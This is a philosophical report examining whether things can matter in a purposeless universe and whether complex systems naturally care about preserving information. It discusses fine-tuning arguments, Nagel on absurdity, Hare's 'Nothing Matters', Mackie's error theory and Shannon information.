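# Nihilism, Cosmic Purpose and Whether Complex Systems Come to Care

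## The two questions and the terms they need

Existential nihilism is the view that human life has no meaning. People often reach it by reasoning that the universe has no purpose and nobody made us for anything, so nothing we do matters. A common reply accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion, because things matter if some beings care about them, and caring arose in nature without anyone planning it. People sometimes add the bolder claim that complicated things naturally come to care, and that they care about preserving information.

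That leaves two claims to test:

1. The mattering claim: things can matter even if the universe has no purpose.
2. The complexity claim: any sufficiently complex system will by nature care about preserving information.

In this report, a cosmic purpose is a goal that the universe, or whatever made it, has independently of the aims of the creatures in it. To care about something is to be disposed to protect or promote it and to be affected by how it fares. Some writers require only the disposition, and by their definition a thermostat comes close to caring about the temperature of the room.

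Neither claim entails the other. Suppose that only humans care about anything. The mattering claim could still be true, since their children and friendships might matter a great deal, but the complexity claim would be false, because rainforests and stock markets are complex and would care about nothing. Now suppose that every complex system guards its stored information and suffers when it loses some. A nihilist could accept this and still say that nothing these systems care about is worth caring about. Answering the nihilist requires a further ethical claim, which biology cannot establish, that a thing matters if somebody cares about it.

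The complexity claim is also very strong. A single complex system that does not care would refute it, provided that someone fixes the measure of complexity beforehand. Otherwise a defender can always answer that the counterexample was not complex enough. The online essay *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* makes a related but more modest argument about superintelligences alone. It argues that they would want to become more intelligent, would do so by finding better ways to compress complexity, and would therefore keep humanity around as a rich supply of it. Such systems would preserve us as a means to something else, whereas the complexity claim covers every sufficiently complex system and makes caring part of its nature.

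### "Meaning" and "nihilism"

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* lists sense-making, purpose and significance as three senses of "meaning". Someone who asks what the meaning of life is might therefore want an explanation that makes existence intelligible, a goal that existence serves, or assurance that it is important. An answer to one of these requests need not answer the others. For example, a complete physical history of the universe would do much to make our existence intelligible without giving us a purpose.

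It also matters whose meaning is in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026) separates the meaning *of* life, which belongs to the human species as a whole, from meaning *in* life, which belongs to a person's life and comes in degrees. Most analytic philosophers now work on meaning in life. Maitzen (2014) draws a similar line, arguing that scientific naturalism, the denial of non-physical minds and causes, implies that the universe itself has no meaning but leaves room for meaning inside it, such as the meaning that great music has for a listener.

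The philosopher James Tartaglia bases his position on this difference in "Neutral Nihilism", an essay in Hauskeller's collection *Philosophy and Meaning in Life Vol.6* (2025). He uses "nihilism" to mean only that there is no cosmic purpose, which he thinks is true and neither good nor bad news. We call an activity pointless when it fails to serve some goal, as when a person keeps striking wet matches to get a light. If a comedian strikes them to get a laugh, the activity has a point because her goal is different. We could condemn the whole of life as pointless in this sense only if there were a cosmic goal that it failed to serve, and the nihilist holds that there is no such goal. People still have ordinary reasons to act. A strong swimmer who sees a child drowning has every reason to dive in, even if the universe has no purpose.

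So Tartaglia is a nihilist who accepts the mattering claim. The Stanford entry instead uses "nihilism" for the view that none of us can have a meaningful life, which most of the writers it surveys reject. Many disputes about nihilism are between people who are denying different things.

Error theory is the separate view that moral and evaluative claims purport to state objective facts, but that there are no such facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as one of the most common current arguments for nihilism about meaning, but a person can hold either view without the other. An error theorist could believe that a god made humans for a purpose, as a fact about the god's intentions, and deny that the purpose had any objective value. The entry also reports an argument for nihilism by the philosopher Quentin Smith that assumes objective value exists. If every region of space has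 some positive value and space is infinite, then the universe already contains infinite value, and nothing we do can add to the total. One may doubt that empty space has any value, or think that a life gets its meaning from being the source of some value, whether or not the total increases.

### A candle and a hungry cat

When we compare a lit candle with a cat that has not eaten since morning, we can easily confuse four things: that something persists, that it acts so as to persist, that things can go well or badly for it, and that there is a reason to preserve it.

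The flame, the cat and the table all persist from one minute to the next, but the table does so without any work. Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, give the example of a rock, which holds together because its molecules sit in a stable lattice, long after the magma that formed it has cooled. A damaged rock does no work to repair itself. Splitting a rock produces two smaller rocks, whereas a living cell split at an arbitrary point usually falls apart.

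The flame, unlike the table, helps to keep itself going. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) describe how a candle flame keeps the temperature high enough for wax vapour to burn, vaporises more wax, and creates an air current that draws in oxygen and carries off waste. Without these effects, the flame goes out. The cat also keeps itself going, but in many more ways. It cries at the cupboard and searches the floor while its body replaces its worn-out parts.

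It is disputed whether the flame "acts", and the dispute is not only about words. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that if stable or recurrent behaviour were enough for agency, then flames, hurricanes and thermostats would all have it. They reserve "agency" for systems that regenerate their own organisation and also adjust how they interact with their surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. Biologists and philosophers disagree about where the flame falls short. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) puts the step "from a flame to a cell" at closure, the point where a system's processes maintain one another and so maintain the whole. Mossio and colleagues allow that a flame already has a simple kind of closure, but argue that it lacks the division of labour that gives parts their functions. Everything in the flame feeds a single pattern, while a cell builds a membrane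 and DNA that do different jobs.

Now suppose a draught puts the candle out. Few people would say that this is bad for the flame. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, remark that we do not describe a flame as valuing the oxygen it depends on, and they question whether the circular organisation of living things gives us any better right to say that they value things. Yet going hungry surely is bad for the cat. What makes the cat different from the flame?

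Mossio and colleagues would say that the difference is smaller than it seems. In their view, because a self-maintaining system exists only through what it does, its activity has an "intrinsic relevance for the system itself", and the conditions of its existence become the norms it has to meet. Christensen and Bickhard likewise call a process useful to a system when it contributes to the system's continued self-production. These definitions are clear, and they let a biologist say that a heart is failing without guessing at anybody's purposes. They are also broad. Christensen and Bickhard count species and cities among the self-producing systems, and one can agree that drains are useful to a city in their sense while doubting that a city, as distinct from its residents, has a life that goes well or badly. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, criticises the claim that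 norms of this kind hold independently of any observer.

I think the weak point is the word "must", and any sceptic would agree. A flame must draw in air or it will go out, but that gives it a stake in drawing in air only if going out is bad for it, which is what is in dispute. We have another reason to say that hunger is bad for the cat, since the cat presumably feels hungry.

The last term is "reason", which means a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, as distinct from a cause that makes it happen. Low blood sugar is among the causes of the cat's crying, while the cat's hunger is a reason for its owner to open a tin. Nobody has a reason to shut the window for the flame's sake, though someone reading by its light may have their own reason to shut it. A reason to preserve a thing need not depend on anything being good for that thing. A letter from a dead grandmother may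 be worth keeping even though keeping it does not benefit the letter. Conversely, the fact that something is good for the cat's fleas gives the cat's owner very little reason to provide it.

### From "is" to "ought"

Moving from a claim about the cat's condition to one about the owner's duty requires an explanation. In Book III, Part I of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume complained that writers on morality left out this kind of explanation. They would make a series of statements about God or human affairs, all joined by "is" and "is not", and then without notice every statement would contain an "ought". Hume argued that because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", a writer who introduces it must explain how it follows from what came before.

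Hume had led up to this point with an example from nature. An acorn falls from an oak, and the sapling that grows from it eventually overtops the parent tree and kills it. The sapling has the same relation to the oak as a child who murders a parent has to that parent, because each destroys the cause of its own existence. Yet nobody blames the sapling. If someone objects that the sapling has no will, Hume replies that a will is only what causes the deed and does not change the relation between the two parties. He concluded that we find vice by looking into ourselves and noticing a feeling of disapproval, not by examining the relations between things.

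Pigden argues in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011) that less follows from the gap between "is" and "ought" than people often suppose. He reads Hume as making a point about logic, that a valid argument cannot deliver in its conclusion what its premises do not contain. There are trivial exceptions, such as inferring from "the cat is hungry" that either the cat is hungry or you ought to burn the house down, but this inference would be just as valid with any other words in place of "ought". The point also leaves room for principles that are true by definition. "Fritz has no wife" does not follow from "Fritz is a bachelor" by logical form alone, but it does once we add what "bachelor" means. Perhaps some similar truth connects suffering with badness. Hume himself defined virtue by what an unbiased spectator would approve of, which is a natural fact about people. So the gap does not prove that ethics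 lacks an objective basis, but anyone who argues from "is" to "ought" must state the extra premise.

The premise is easy to supply for the cat: one ought to relieve an animal's hunger when one easily can. It is much harder to supply for the complexity claim, because even if every complex system did guard its information, it would not follow that anyone ought to help, or that the information was worth guarding.

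The nihilist faces the same demand, though this is less often noticed. "The universe has no purpose" is a description. If "nothing is worth doing" is an evaluation, getting from the first to the second requires a premise such as "only what serves a cosmic purpose is worth doing", which a person who cares about a drowning child has little reason to accept. Tartaglia compares this to the statement that smoking causes cancer, which most people count against smoking only because they already object to cancer.

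### Bits, and what it could mean to preserve them

The complexity claim also depends on the word "information", which has an exact meaning quite different from its everyday one. A fair coin toss has two equally likely results, so learning which came up settles one yes-or-no question. That amount of information is one bit. Ten tosses give ten bits, because there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely sequences.

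For results that are not equally likely, the mathematician Claude Shannon gave a general formula in 1948. If the possible results have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information in learning the result is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

This quantity is the Shannon entropy. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because the result is seldom a surprise, and a coin with two heads has zero.

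One thing carries information about another when the two are correlated. If a friend watches a fair coin toss and writes down the result, the note carries one bit of information about the toss. If the friend gets it wrong one time in ten, the note carries about 0.53 bits. This is syntactic information, and the amount is the same whether the toss decides who washes the dishes or who is shot. Describing significance requires another concept, such as semantic information, which is the part of a system's correlation with its surroundings that the system needs to keep existing.

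Preserving information in the most literal sense is a problematic goal, because in standard physics nobody can fail at it. The New Atlantis' *Meaning in a Silent Universe* recounts the French physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea that an intelligence vast enough to know the position and velocity of every particle could work out the whole future. It could also work out the past. Under the classical laws of motion, two different exact states of an isolated system never turn into the same state, so the present state fixes the earlier ones. Quantum mechanics has a similar rule for a system that evolves undisturbed, but physicists disagree about whether measurement breaks it and have argued for decades about whether black holes do.

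If the grandmother's letter is burned in the candle flame, its words are still there in principle, in the exact motions of the ash, smoke, warmed air and escaping light. This is compatible with the law that entropy tends always to increase. The Conversation's *Life may be a guide to the evolution of the cosmos* explains entropy as the degree of disorder in a physical system. It reflects how many microscopic arrangements fit a rough description such as "a puff of smoke", and burning the letter raises that number enormously. But the particles still have one exact arrangement, which a Laplacean intelligence could trace back to the ink.

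The complexity claim has content only if it concerns information that somebody or something can lose. If preserving information meant preserving this exact record, burning a library would preserve as much as maintaining it, and a system would have nothing to protect. Preserving information must therefore mean keeping it organised, accessible or useful. Information can have one of these properties without another. A letter in a cipher whose key has vanished is highly organised but unreadable, and a telephone directory from 1974 is easy to read but useful to hardly anyone. A defender of the complexity claim has to say which of these properties a complex system will care about, and the choice affects how plausible the claim is.

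This report applies the two claims to nine cases, each chosen because it makes distinctions that the candle and the cat only begin to make. The first cases are thought experiments involving beings who plainly can care. They concern a universe with a purpose, a student who decides that nothing matters, and Sisyphus made to love his stone. The next cases come from nature and models of it: hurricanes and food-storing birds, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, simulated agents that share one another's hunger, and Darwin's bees, whose imagined morality raises the question of whether the origin of our values undermines them. Proposals to treat information as good in itself follow, because by then it is clearer what they would have us protect. Artificial systems come last because a designer may have chosen their goal.

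## A universe with a purpose: would it give our lives meaning?

The argument for nihilism starts from the premise that the universe has no purpose. Most religious believers reject that premise, and so do a few philosophers who do not believe in the God of the Bible or the Quran. If the universe does have a purpose, would that give our lives a meaning they would otherwise lack?

### Goff's argument from fine-tuning

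Philip Goff's *Purposeful universe* begins with the constants of physics, numbers that physicists can measure but cannot derive from anything deeper. Several of them had to fall within a very narrow range for life to be possible. His main example is the cosmological constant, which governs the accelerating expansion of space and is positive but extremely small. If it had been a bit larger, matter would have flown apart too fast to form stars or planets. If it had been negative, he says, the universe would have collapsed almost at once. Either the constants have these values by coincidence, or they have them because they are right for life. Goff calls the second option cosmic purpose.

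Philosophy Now's *Does the Cosmos Have a Purpose* gives an estimate by the physicist Luke Barnes that the odds of getting a life-permitting universe are 1 in 10¹³⁵. To see how much work such a number does, write L for the fact that our universe permits life, D for the hypothesis that something directed it towards life, and C for chance. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, then gives

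P(D | L) / P(C | L) = [P(D) / P(C)] × [P(L | D) / P(L | C)]

Suppose that before looking at the physics we thought direction was a trillion times less likely than chance. If direction would make a life-permitting universe almost certain, the evidence multiplies its odds by about 10¹³⁵, making it about 10¹²³ times more likely than chance. The 10¹³⁵ estimate is the weak point, because we have observed only one universe and nobody knows how likely other values of the constants were. A deeper theory might even show that the constants could not have been different. Goff acknowledges that the evidence may not survive in future physics.

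Some people think the existence of a universe with life needs no explanation, since we could not have observed a universe without it. Goff borrows a reply from the philosopher John Leslie, in which five expert marksmen fire at you from close range for more than an hour and every shot misses. You would suspect that somebody had tampered with the guns, even though you would not be there to wonder about it if they had hit you.

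The multiverse is a more serious rival. If there are enormously many universes with different constants, we should expect some to permit life, and living things can only find themselves in one of those. Goff believed this for a long time but gave it up because of the requirement of total evidence, the rule that we should reason from the most specific evidence we have. A great many universes would make it likely that *some* universe permits life, but no likelier that *this* one does. He compares a visitor who walks into a casino, sees a woman winning again and again at roulette, and concludes that the casino must be full. His shorter version for Oxford University Press (2024) uses a monkey typing English, where our evidence is that this monkey is doing it, not merely that some monkey is. Goff then adds to the casino example a sniper who will shoot the visitor unless the first gambler she meets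 is on a lucky run. The visitor could not have lived to see an unlucky gambler, yet the inference to a full casino looks as bad as before.

The philosopher Ian Hacking named this kind of mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy in 1987, and philosophers still disagree about whether believers in the multiverse commit it. Believers can reply with a different story. Suppose the casino keeps a guest asleep in a car outside, wakes her only when somebody at any table has a spectacular run, and takes her to that table. When she wakes beside a lucky gambler, she has evidence that many people are playing, because with few players she would probably still be asleep. Which story fits our case depends on whether we, or observers with relevantly similar evidence, could have existed in another universe if this one had been barren. That question is hard, and Goff seems premature in being confident that the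 multiverse inference is a plain fallacy.

Goff gives a separate answer to cosmologists who believe in many universes for other reasons. Some think space as a whole never stops inflating and our universe is one bubble in it. This would help to explain fine-tuning only if the constants varied from bubble to bubble, and Goff says there is no empirical evidence that they do.

Goff does not conclude from this that there is an all-powerful and perfectly good God. He argues that such a God would have no right to let people suffer in natural disasters for the sake of some greater good, just as a doctor has no right to kill one patient and use the organs to save five. He considers Thomas Nagel's idea that the laws of nature have goals built into them, and also the idea of a designer with limited power who did the best it could. In the essay, he prefers the view that the universe is itself a conscious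 mind. McKee (2025), in *Philip Goff*, reports that Goff has since moved to what he calls a heretical form of Christianity.

Philip Goff's argument for cosmic purpose depends on the claim that life needs a special explanation, even though other improbable things, such as his own birth after a long series of accidents, do not. He compares life to a lottery winner. If Jo Bloggs wins, we put it down to luck, but if the partner of the lottery's boss wins, we suspect a fix, because he stood out before the draw. Goff thinks life stands out in the same way because it has objective value. His argument therefore uses the value of life as evidence for the purpose, so if he is right about that value, life does not get it from the purpose. An error theorist, who thinks there are no objective values, will need some other reason to treat life as special.

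### A purpose that leaves us out

Even if the universe has a purpose, we may have nothing to do with it. In *What If God Is Just Not That Into You?*, Tim Mulgan defends this possibility, which he calls "ananthropocentric purposivism". On this view, the universe exists for a reason, but humans are irrelevant to that reason and exist by accident. He draws on both sides of the debate about God. The arguments for God, if they work, show that there is some creator or purpose, but not that it is benevolent. Suffering and the scale of the universe count against a creator who cares about us, but not against one whose interests lie elsewhere. Kahane, in *Is the Universe Indifferent?*, makes a related point about fine-tuning. By itself, fine-tuning would show only that valuable things can appear somewhere at some time, which is compatible with an almost entirely empty universe and with dreadful things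 happening to the few creatures in it.

Mulgan thinks such a purpose could still matter to us. It would give us an extra reason to study cosmology or metaphysics, and we might admire or imitate a creator who took no notice of us. If we knew the purpose, we could also use it to rank our activities. For example, if God made the universe because it contains complex phenomena united by simple mathematical laws, we would have a new reason to prefer complex, ordered creative work to frivolous pleasures.

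That last suggestion works only if the creator was right to value such things. Mulgan can assume this because his indifferent God is morally perfect. But suppose the creator happened to like clouds of hydrogen. The universe would then have a purpose, and we might be very curious about it, but that would not give anyone a reason to make hydrogen. Similarly, if the universe's purpose were to preserve information, that alone would not give us a reason to preserve any.

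### Nagel on small bodies, short lives and cutlets

In "The Absurd" (1971), Nagel argued that the usual reasons for calling life absurd are bad, and that a larger purpose would not remove the absurdity.

Nagel rejected several common arguments that life is absurd. One is that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He replied that, by the same reasoning, nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our doings will not matter then. Others point to the shortness of our lives or the smallness of our bodies. But if a life of seventy years is absurd, an eternal one would be infinitely absurd, and it is hard to see what we would gain by being large enough to fill the universe. Another argument is that we study to get a job, work to earn money, spend the money on staying alive, and then die, so the whole chain of reasons leads nowhere. Nagel answered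 that such chains end all the time within life. Someone who takes an aspirin for a headache, or stops a child from touching a hot stove, needs no further justification.

Nagel admitted that it was unclear why our smallness nevertheless *feels* connected with meaninglessness. Kahane (2013) offers an explanation in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*. A pain is just as bad in a vast universe as in a tiny one, but its significance, or how much attention it deserves, depends on what else of value is in view. A tragedy that fills pages of the Didcot Gazette may get only a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire, and we feel similarly insignificant when we look at the night sky. But empty space deserves no attention, so if there is little or nothing of value out there, we may be enormously significant. Kahane thinks we cannot yet tell.

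For Nagel, absurdity is a clash between aspiration and reality, as when someone declares their love over the telephone to a recorded announcement. He thinks our lives are absurd because we cannot help taking them seriously, yet can always step back and see that the concerns behind this seriousness are open to doubt. J. David Velleman objects in *Life Absurd?* that such examples are ridiculous rather than absurd. It is ridiculous if your trousers fall down in front of the Queen, whereas the idiot's tale in *Macbeth* is absurd because it signifies nothing. If Velleman is right, Nagel has shown that we look silly from a distance, but not that our lives make no sense.

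Nagel asked us to imagine learning that breeders had developed the human race as food for other creatures. Human life would then literally have a purpose, but he argued that this would not give it meaning, for two reasons. We would still not know whether the creatures' own lives had any significance, and even if our lives meant something to *them*, it is unclear how that would make our lives meaningful to *us*.

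Nagel did not think that a nobler purpose than being raised as food for other creatures would solve the problem. People look for meaning in service to the state, the revolution, science or the glory of God. But if we can step back from our own aims and ask what their point is, we can ask the same about these larger purposes, and we stop asking only when we are content to stop.

This argument works against anyone who thinks that a purpose confers meaning by being larger or longer-lasting than we are. It works less well against someone who says that God's purpose is the right place to stop asking for reasons, since being able to doubt something is not the same as having a reason to doubt it. We can ask whether a child's agony is really bad, but being able to ask is hardly evidence that it is not. Someone who stops at the need to keep a child's hand off a hot stove can use the same defence,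 and does not need the larger purpose.

Nagel later asked how we can bring into our individual lives a recognition of our relation to the universe as a whole. In *Intelligibility without meaning*, Malachowski complains that Nagel expects a secular answer to satisfy hopes that are really religious.

### The loving creator

A theist can fairly object that the example of creatures raising us for food proves very little, because those creatures, unlike God, do not love us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the most influential religious account, on which a life is meaningful exactly to the degree that it fulfils a purpose assigned by a perfectly good God. Its defenders usually argue that only God's purpose could be the source of binding moral rules or objective value.

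We can test whether meaning comes from a cosmic purpose or from that purpose's goodness by varying the two separately. In one case from *Neutral Nihilism* (Tartaglia, 2025), a sadistic deity has created humans because she enjoys watching them suffer. A man drags himself up the 583 steps of a Portuguese sanctuary on bleeding knees to honour a kind god who does not exist. He serves the cosmic purpose well, but he is worse off than his exact double in a universe with no purpose. In another case, two great artists lead identical lives devoted to beauty, one in a universe whose purpose is beauty and the other in a universe with no purpose. Tartaglia sees no reason for the second artist to mind the lack of one, because creating beauty is a good thing to do with a life anyway.

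These cases suggest that any meaning a cosmic purpose gave our lives would come from its goodness. Plato raised a similar problem in the *Euthyphro*, and Brooke Alan Trisel, in *Why the indifference of the universe is irrelevant to life's meaning*, adapts it to a universe with preferences. Does the universe's preference make an action right, or does the universe prefer the action because it is already right? If the preference makes it right, something terrible could become right because the universe happened to prefer it. If the action is right regardless, the preference is at best advice whose reliability we would have to check.

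Theists often reply that God could not command cruelty, because it would be contrary to God's loving nature. Many add that this nature is itself the standard of goodness. If so, the case of the two artists is misleading, because without God beauty would not be good either. But theists have to defend this claim about the source of value against the many secular accounts of objective value. The claim also means that God's purpose contributes little to the meaning of a life, since a life would have meaning because it was good, and goodness would depend on God's nature. Trisel points out that the reply is not available for a universe with preferences, because the universe is not perfect. Nor is it available for a designer who merely did its best.

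According to the Stanford entry, even religious philosophers now find it hard to deny that lives such as Einstein's or Mandela's would be meaningful without God. Most supernaturalists therefore make the weaker claim that God would greatly *add* to the meaning of our lives. Richard Swinburne says that having a part in God's plan would give a life cosmic significance, rather than significance limited in time and space. Goff takes a similar view of the cosmic purpose he proposes. He thinks that kindness, creativity and the pursuit of knowledge make life meaningful even without it, but that contributing to the good purposes of the whole of reality is about as big a difference as we could hope to make.

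The claim that a cosmic purpose could add meaning to our lives is much more plausible, because rescuing someone would do more good if it also served some vast good. Such a purpose may also have drawbacks. Kurt Baier objected that a God who made people for a purpose would degrade them, and Thaddeus Metz argues that if pleasing God could add greatly to a life's meaning, displeasing God could presumably take away as much.

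A loving creator could offer us love, which a mere goal could not. People who lose a parent miss the parent's love more than the parent's plans for them, and a person may reasonably wish that whoever made them was glad of them. This gives some support to the weaker theist claim, but not to the idea that we would benefit from laws of nature with goals built into them.

### Accepting that there is no purpose

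Tartaglia, Trisel and *The Poetics of Nothingness* (2026) all deny that our lives must be worthless if the universe has no purpose, but they disagree about how we should respond to its lack of purpose.

Tartaglia thinks the lack of a cosmic purpose is neither good nor bad, and explains the usual despair about it as disappointment. It is like being told by a superior being that you will die in a week unless you write and post ten thousand letters. When you have done nine thousand, with two days left, the being tells you that it was joking and will kill you anyway. People who hoped that a cosmic purpose would save them from death react to nihilism in the same way. Others are relieved. The journalist Wendy Syfret, author of *The Sunny Nihilist*, had been making herself ill with the thought that her life ought to be meaningful, and felt better at once when she decided that it was not. Tartaglia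 thinks both reactions come from giving up a false belief, and don't show whether the lack of a purpose is itself good or bad.

Tartaglia is least convincing about a good deity. In another of his cases, one man worships a good deity who exists, while his double leads the same life but worships a deity who does not. Tartaglia grants that the first life is better, but says the second man misses out only in the trivial sense that we all miss out by not belonging to a species with an average lifespan of 150 years. Many people would not find an extra seventy years trivial, and someone who has prayed to nobody for decades seems to have missed something important beyond the wasted time. Tartaglia reports that Metz regards the lack of cosmic meaning as the absence of a good, though not one to worry about much. Metz's view seems closer to the truth if the purpose would have involved a loving God,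 though Tartaglia's indifference is easier to share if the cosmos would merely have aimed at beauty.

Trisel is more optimistic, because he believes that knowledge, loving relationships and achievements are valuable in themselves and that the universe contains plenty of them. He compares being angry at the universe to being angry at someone for ignoring you when they are in a coma. He also doubts that a caring universe would improve our lives. If it sympathised with the victims of a hurricane but could not help them, some people might be happier for a while, but they would soon stop thinking about the sympathy, and it would give them no guidance on what to do.

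Kahane replies that people's real complaint is that the world runs on laws that take no account of good and evil, so pointless suffering is common. They find this chilling, and Trisel's caring but powerless universe would do nothing about it. A child's cancer would be just as terrible if kindly aliens were already watching us and grieving over every misfortune. The complaint gives no support to nihilism, since it presupposes that suffering matters. Kahane also thinks it a mistake to wish for a different world. If that world contained the same plagues and massacres, they would somehow be justified, which would turn morality upside down. If it did not contain them, neither we nor the victims would exist in it.

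*The Poetics of Nothingness* argues for a more demanding conclusion, that we should take more care of one another because this life is the only one. Its "life-valuable nihilism" rejects divine and eternal sources of value but keeps the values that people discover and create. On this view, we care about things that can be harmed, and murder is wrong because it permanently ends someone's chance to enjoy anything. A starving person cannot wait until heaven or the revolution to eat, so we have a responsibility to fight the social causes of avoidable harm.

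We would probably still have this responsibility if there were an afterlife. According to the paper, if we knew that a god would redeem the innocent in heaven, we would have no reason to improve life on earth. But a toothache is worth treating today even if it will certainly stop tomorrow.

The paper's argument for the infinite value of each person is weaker still. It says that each of us was almost immeasurably unlikely to exist, that rarity increases value, and that irreplaceable things are therefore infinitely valuable. But a well-shuffled pack of cards is almost certainly in an order no pack has been in before, and nobody values it for that. Rarity can make us value something more if we already have a reason to want it. A better reason to protect people, which the paper also gives, is that they feel, have needs and imagine futures for themselves. Trisel would say that what they care about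 can be valuable in itself, while Tartaglia's position requires only that it be valuable to them. Discovering a cosmic purpose would not settle which of them is right.

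## Hare's student, who decided that nothing matters

The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that things matter only by mattering to somebody, and he once used this idea to talk a house guest out of despair. He tells the story in *Nothing Matters* (1972), an essay he wrote in 1957. A Swiss boy of about 18, from a Protestant family in Lausanne, was staying with the Hares in Oxford. He was cheerful, vigorous and sincerely religious. The Hares put their few French books by his bed, including Albert Camus's novel *L'Étranger*, whose narrator, awaiting execution, shouts at a prison chaplain that nothing matters. The boy read it and came to the same conclusion. About a week into his stay, he asked for cigarettes, though he had not smoked before, and smoked them one after another in his room. He was silent at meals, ate little at dinner, and then said he was going for a walk.

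Hare's response was to ask him what the word "matters" is for. Michael Hauskeller, in Daily Philosophy's *Nothing Matters. Or Does It?*, goes through the argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. When we say that something matters, we express concern about it.
2. Concern is always somebody's concern.
3. So when the student says "nothing matters", this is true only if he is not concerned about anything.
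4. The student is concerned about many things.
5. So some things matter to him, and it is false that nothing matters.

Hare also thought the student had been misled by the word "matters". It looks like "chatters", so we expect mattering to be something that things do. When we can't find things doing it, we conclude that nothing matters, but we should have looked at what we ourselves care about. The student admitted that he was concerned about many things, and by Hare's account that ended the crisis.

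The fourth step is true of the student, who was plainly upset, but not of everyone. Kahane, in *If Nothing Matters* (2015), describes patients with brain damage that destroys motivation but leaves them able to think and speak. One, a formerly active university professor, would sit motionless in front of his doctor, waiting for the next question. When asked what he had been thinking about, he said that he had been thinking of nothing. Another explained after she recovered that her mind had been empty, that "Nothing mattered," and that she had not talked because she had nothing to say.

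By Hare's account, what the patient said was true, at least of her. But suppose a nurse had told her that her recovery mattered. Hare would have to say that the nurse was expressing the nurse's own concern, and so was not disagreeing with the patient. Most of us would think the nurse was also making a claim about the recovery.

### What the student may have been asking

Hauskeller is inclined to agree with Hare, because he does not see how things could matter without mattering to someone. But he notices that a person who says "nothing matters" does not feel contradicted when told that some things matter to him, because he already knew that. In a dialogue Hauskeller invents, Jack is extremely concerned that nothing matters, and adds that his concern does not really matter either. Jack then struggles to explain what he means. He retreats to the claim that nothing we do will make a difference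 in five billion years, when the sun swallows the Earth, and soon suggests that they go for a drink.

Jack could have said that his concern was real but that nothing deserved it. Someone who is terrified of a harmless spider can ask whether there is anything to be afraid of without doubting the terror. If the student was asking whether the things he cared about were *worth* caring about, pointing out that he cared about them did not answer him. Kahane reads "nothing matters" this way, as the claim that nothing deserves our attention or concern.

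Hauskeller points out that Hare himself uses the word to express more than his own concern. Hare ends by advising his readers to prize things whose "true value" only people who have fought hard for it can see. He is telling us that these things *should* matter to us, and that we might fail to see it. If having value just meant having value to us, we could not fail to see it. Hare could reply that "you should prize this" also expresses something about the speaker, a prescription he is willing to address to everybody. But the student could then ask why he should follow it.

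Hauskeller suggests distinguishing what matters *to* us from what matters *for* us. The patient's illness did not matter to her, but it mattered for her, because it made her life much worse. This distinction explains how we can be mistaken about value while keeping value tied to somebody's life. Bird (2011), in *Ethics in a Permissive Society*, reports a similar distinction the philosopher Mortimer Adler drew between what people want and what they need. He notes that saying a person wants or needs something is not a moral claim until somebody adds that the person ought to get it. A determined nihilist will accept that illness makes lives worse and ask why anyone ought to care about that.

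### Two worlds with the same people in them

Hare thought this further question was empty. He asks us to imagine one world with objective values built into its fabric and another in which those values have vanished. The people in both worlds go on being concerned about exactly the same things. Hare says the difference between the two worlds is "none whatever".

J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), grants that people could value things in the same way in both worlds, but he says that something validates some of their concerns only in the first world. He compares Hare to philosophers who see no difference between the ordinary world and one that contains only minds and their ideas, because people would have the same experiences in both. Those two worlds surely differ, since only the ordinary one contains tables.

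Mackie adds that Hare made the difference look smaller by starting with people who already have all their concerns. Suppose a cook in each world comes to care about the suffering of lobsters. In the first world, she could come to care just by discovering a fact, as she might discover that an oyster had gone bad. In the second, even if she learned everything about lobsters, she would still need a new feeling before she cared.

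Mackie was an error theorist who believed that we live in the second world. Kahane shows how someone might get from there to the student's conclusion:

1. Nothing matters objectively.
2. For something to matter just is for it to matter objectively.
3. So nothing matters.

The second premise is a conceptual claim about what it is to matter, and the conclusion does not follow without it. But Hare needs a conceptual premise too. "The student cares about his friends" implies "his friends matter" only if to matter is just to be something that somebody cares about. In his paper on cosmic insignificance, Kahane makes the same complaint about Bernard Williams, who dismissed absolute importance as an illusion and inferred that our activities can have significance only from our own point of view.

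There are at least three views of the student's conclusion. Hare thought the student had misunderstood the word "matters". A realist, who believes in objective values, will say that he understood the word but was mistaken about the world, since suffering, for example, does objectively matter. The third possibility, which Kahane credits to Mackie, is that the realist is right about what the word means but Hare is right that there are no objective values, in which case the student was correct.

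Kahane argues against rejecting the second premise simply because some things obviously matter. The premise is a claim about our concepts, and the badness of suffering is an odd sort of evidence about those. It might count against the first premise instead. Someone who is surer that a child's agony matters than of any metaethical theory has good grounds for thinking the argument fails somewhere, but this does not favour Hare's way out over the realist's.

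Even if the student was correct, his despair made no sense. If nothing matters, it does not matter that nothing matters, a point Nagel had made against Camus. Mackie went further and denied that nihilism about objective values should change how we live, writing that it "is not a good reason for abandoning subjective concern". Kahane finds this peculiar because, if there are no reasons of any kind, we have no reason either to stop caring about things or to go on caring about them. The only remaining question is what we would in fact do.

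### Would we go on caring?

Hare stipulated that the people in his second world keep their concerns. Kahane doubts that they would if they found out which world they were in. Someone who comes to believe that there are no witches stops believing that his neighbour is a witch. Similarly, someone who really came to believe that nothing matters would stop believing that freedom or friendship matters. When we decide that something is worthless, we usually stop caring about it, just as a keen bird-watcher who concludes that bird-watching is pointless is unlikely to keep getting up at dawn to do it.

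Kahane infers that most of our concerns would fade if we came to believe in nihilism. We would probably still avoid pain, hunger and cold, and still like sensory pleasures, but we would lose our ideals, our long-term plans and the projects that make us who we are. He thinks this would be something close to death, so he says we should fear *believing* in nihilism, not nihilism itself. Wrongly believing that nothing matters could do us great harm, whereas if nothing does matter, there is no harm in wrongly believing that some things do.

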